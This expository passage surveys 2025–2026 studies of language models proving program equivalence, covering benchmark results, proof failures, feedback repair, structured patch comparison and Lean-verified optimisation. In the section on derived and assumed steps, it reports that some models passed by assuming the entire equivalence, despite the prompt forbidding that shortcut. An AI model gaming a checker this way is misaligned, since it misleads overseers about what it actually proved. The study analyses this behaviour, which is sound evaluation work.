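The proof shows only that the loops stay in step, not what they compute. Some equivalent loops don't stay in step, such as one of Naumann's examples, which computes a factorial but does useful work only on every second pass. A simple invariant is enough to prove it equivalent to an ordinary factorial loop only if the prover matches each pass of the ordinary loop with two passes of this one. Pairing the steps and finding the invariant take insight, but checking them is mechanical.

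### Two fluent explanations with the same gap

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, show how an explanation can hide a missing invariant. Their example compares a program that processes one row of an image of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, with an optimised version of that program. For each pixel, an inner loop updates `x` and `y` repeatedly, starting from 0, and the outer loop adds the number of updates to a total. The original program resets `x` and `y` to 0 at the end of every pixel except the last, while the optimised one resets them at the start of every pixel except the first.

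Wang and colleagues asked GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5 whether the programs are equivalent and why. The programs are equivalent, and each model got the verdict right in all three of its answers. The two explanations they print are incomplete. The table shows why, by giving the value of `x` at the top of the outer loop in a run with two pixels.

| Moment | `x` in the original | `x` in the optimised version |
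|---|---|---|
| Before the first pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Between the pixels | 0 | 5 |
| After the last pixel | 38 | 38 |

Opus claimed that `x` and `y` have the same values in both programs at the top of the outer loop, which is false between pixels. Its next step correctly described when each program resets them, but did not acknowledge that this contradicts the claim. Sol correctly wrote that the resets correspond for every processed pixel, but it omitted how the two programs' states relate between one program's reset and the other's, which its pixel-by-pixel argument needs.

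A correct invariant needs a separate case for each row of the table. When Wang and colleagues asked for a formal proof, Opus found that invariant and built an 87-step derivation that passed every check. The check fails if the invariant is the claim from Opus's free-form explanation. Sol's first formal proof had no gaps. So a gap in a model's explanation is weak evidence that the model can't fill it, and a fluent explanation may still have gaps.

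### Two hundred pairs in two unfamiliar languages

Wang and colleagues then tested five models on 100 pairs of short programs, each written in two small languages they had designed. One language, ProcLang-Obs, has ordinary loops and branches but uses unusual symbols for operators, such as □ for addition and ★ for "less than". The other, ProcLang-Alt, uses the same symbols and inverts the conditions, so that a loop repeats while its condition is false. A model can't have memorised programs in these languages, though it may well know the algorithms.

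Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the program templates and proposed rewrites that changed the control flow. Each pair of programs has 25 to 86 statements in total, with a median of 42. Wang and colleagues kept a pair only if cvc5, an automatic solver for logical formulas, confirmed that the programs were equivalent.

Each model first gave a verdict with a free-form explanation, and separately wrote a proof. A checker tested whether each step followed the rules of the logic, and cvc5 tested the remaining logical claims. The table gives the percentages of correct verdicts and accepted proofs. The last column shows results for both languages combined when the model could revise its proof after feedback.

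| Model | Verdict, Obs | Verdict, Alt | Proof, Obs | Proof, Alt | Proof with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 | over 97 |
| Opus-5.5 | 99 | 83 | 59 | 50 | 97.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 80 | 53 | 53 | 79.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 91 | 66 | 45 | 36 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98 | 96 | 39 | 41 | about 50 |
| All five | 96.2 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 54.8 | 79.7 |

(The figure for Qwen follows from the overall rate and the other models' results.)

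Every model gave the right verdict at least 66% of the time, while the share of proofs accepted without feedback ranged from 36% to 94%. Qwen nearly always gave the right verdict but had the fewest accepted proofs. In 377 of the 1,000 attempts, a model gave the right verdict but no acceptable proof. The totals imply that in 35 others, a model wrote an acceptable proof but gave the wrong verdict.

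All the pairs are equivalent, so the verdict columns measure only how often a model wrongly rejects a clone. Luna did this on 34% of the pairs with inverted conditions. A model could score better on these columns by habitually answering "equivalent", but that habit wouldn't produce a valid derivation.

Even so, the benchmark can't show whether a model given a false claim of equivalence would notice the difference or keep trying to prove the claim. The nearest evidence comes from a side test in which each model judged individual steps from its own proofs. The models accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 steps that cvc5 had refuted. Recognising a false step about a fragment is probably easier than finding the one flaw in a whole program, so the error rate may be higher on whole programs.

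### Why proofs failed, and what feedback repaired

A rejected proof doesn't always mean the model misread the programs. Of the 436 proofs rejected at first, the checker couldn't parse 170. Opus's first responses were malformed on 58 of 200 tasks but contained a refuted claim on only 7, so its low unaided score was mostly due to formatting errors. The proof prompt also omitted the rules for running programs, which the free-form prompt included, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a proof.

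Other failures are more informative about reasoning. In one pair of programs, the loops compute the same product, one as `counter * factor` and the other as `counter * 2`. GLM's invariant omitted that `factor` is 2, so its claim about the loop bodies was false. The invariant allowed `counter` to be −3 and `factor` to be −1, which gives products of 3 and −6. Luna's steps were often individually true but didn't fit together. Of its 161 first responses whose assumed claims all held, 23 had a false link between steps, usually because one fragment didn't guarantee what the next one required.

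With feedback, a model could correct its formatting, extend its proof, and revise the whole argument twice after the checker listed the faulty steps. The overall acceptance rate rose from 56.4% to about 80%, and the two strongest models, Sol and Opus, exceeded 97%. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, because Wang and colleagues scored the best of up to three proofs and didn't test the same number of retries without feedback.

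The procedure also broke some proofs that had already passed. It turned 303 of the 436 rejected proofs into accepted ones, which should have made 867 in total, but only 797 passed in the end, so 70 must have gone from passing to failing. The likely cause is that the procedure inserts new sub-proofs before checking them, and a faulty one makes a sound proof fail. Keeping every first proof that passed would have raised the final rate to 86.7%.

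### Derived steps and assumed steps

The proof format lets a model write "assume this" for a claim about two fragments instead of deriving it. The proof passes if cvc5 can confirm the claim, so an accepted proof may contain a lot of the model's reasoning or almost none.

Wang and colleagues measured this by counting the program statements covered by the remaining assumptions. On the 146 tasks where both Sol and Luna ended with accepted proofs, assumptions covered 6.61% of the statements for Sol and 76.62% for Luna. No assumptions remained in 93 of Sol's proofs and two of Luna's. In one task, a pair of loops contained an `if` with its two branches swapped. Sol proved that the swap makes no difference, while Luna assumed that the entire loop bodies were equivalent and left the rest to the solver.

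In the extreme case, a model assumes the whole equivalence. Of Luna's 81 proofs accepted without feedback, 38 derived nothing, as did 50 of Qwen's 80. Leaving these out cuts Luna's acceptance rate from 40.5% to 21.5% and Qwen's from 40% to 15%. The benchmark unintentionally rewards this strategy because it contains only pairs that cvc5 had already confirmed as a whole, so a model that assumed everything would probably pass nearly every time. The prompt forbids using assumptions as a shortcut, but proofs that do this still count as accepted.

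The two kinds of step also give different guarantees about loops. Deriving a claim about a loop requires an invariant and a check of one pass, and the result then holds for any number of passes. For an assumed claim, cvc5 normally checks only a limited number of passes, between 10 and 80, and represents numbers with 16 bits, so the claim may be false for a longer run. This probably matters little here, because the benchmark's loops are short, but it would matter for ordinary software. The derived proofs also depend on 16-bit arithmetic wherever cvc5 checks the link between two steps.

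Sol used the loop rule, which requires finding an invariant, in 77.1% of its accepted first proofs, and Luna used it in 17.3%. Finding invariants for loops in an unfamiliar notation is better evidence that a model follows a program's behaviour than any number of correct verdicts. Sol did less of this as the pairs got harder. Wang and colleagues had inserted up to two extra computations into each pair, written differently in the two programs. The share of Sol's accepted first proofs that had no assumptions fell from 60 of 68 for pairs with no insertions to 16 of 53 for pairs with two.

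### Structured arguments about patches

Nobody has written formal rules for most of the code in a large repository, which may mix several languages and frameworks. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, therefore ask for something less strict. Their agents compare two patches meant to fix the same bug and decide whether the repository's tests would give the same results with either one. The agents can read the code but can't run it.

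In the structured version, the agent must fill in a template by stating what each patch changes, tracing every relevant test through both patched versions of the code, and giving either a test whose result would differ or a reason why none exists.

The template helped an agent compare two patches to Django that are both meant to print the last two digits of a year. The first patch calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. Without the template, the agent assumed that this was Python's built-in `format` and declared the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the Django file has its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes.

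Ugare and Chandra tested this on 170 pairs that they had chosen to be difficult, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8%. The published percentages fit 100 equivalent pairs and 70 inequivalent ones. On that split, correct answers rose from 78 to 93 for the equivalent pairs and from 55 to 58 for the inequivalent ones. The template evidently made the agent much better at confirming that different-looking patches do the same thing, but only slightly better at finding differences, despite the Django example.

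They also compared 200 patches that a coding agent had written for real bugs with the developers' fixes. Half of the agent's patches were correct. Opus 4.5 scored 93.0% with the template, 87.0% without it, and 86.0% with only the bug report and the patches. A simple text-similarity measure scored 73%, with its threshold chosen on the test data. The template raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by seven points, but it didn't improve that model's score on a separate task, finding the faulty lines in Java programs.

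These certificates are in English, and no program checks them. Ugare and Chandra write that the agent can't skip cases, but their own error analysis found agents that assumed what a function did without tracing it, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it. In a related test of answering questions about code, an agent traced five functions carefully but missed that later code already handled the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer. The definition of equivalence is also loose, since it covers only what the tests check.

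Others have tried to add automatic checks. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes software that determines which analyses a certificate must include and requires each to cite specific lines of code. This catches missing evidence, but a certificate can cite the right lines and still reach a wrong conclusion. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) translates a model's argument about two programs into formal statements, which a verifier tests against the code. In 3 of 20 examples, the verifier gave a wrong result because its analysis of the code was incomplete, even though the model had invented nothing.

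### What proofs add and what they cost

A proof gives the most protection when someone has a reason to exploit the tests. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to make programs faster and to prove each new version equivalent to the old one. They cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs accepted by an earlier optimisation system that relied on tests.

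Their agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote in Lean, a language that lets people both run programs and prove things about them. A small trusted part of Lean checks every proof. The agents produced faster versions of 156 of the 189 functions, with proofs that Lean accepted.

Some of these are clones that use a different algorithm. One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying every choice of elements, which takes exponential time. The agent's version fills in a table and ran more than 4,000 times faster. Its proof had to connect each table entry with the original recursion, for every remainder of the list and every previous element. No token-by-token comparison would suggest that the two functions are equivalent, but the proof shows that they are for every list.

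This approach requires the code to be in Lean. Ye and colleagues translated programs from C, C++, Go and Rust, and found that the translations typically ran at about a sixth of the original speed. Only differential testing supports the claim that a translation matches its original, so the proofs relate one Lean function to another and don't establish anything about the original C program. Functions that read files or communicate with other programs are also excluded.

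Writing proofs also takes the model a lot of computation. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a call that wrote or judged a proof produced 12,500 tokens on average, compared with 5,100 for a free-form verdict, and a proof with feedback took several calls. The whole study cost about $3,900 for programs of a few dozen statements. Ugare and Chandra's template, which yields no formal proof, made Opus take 2.8 times as many steps on the difficult pairs.

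Proving equivalence may be worth the effort for benchmark builders, who would need to do it only once. A set of proved rewrites like those of Ye and colleagues would supply clones with new algorithms and reliable labels, but only for functions whose equivalence a model had already proved.
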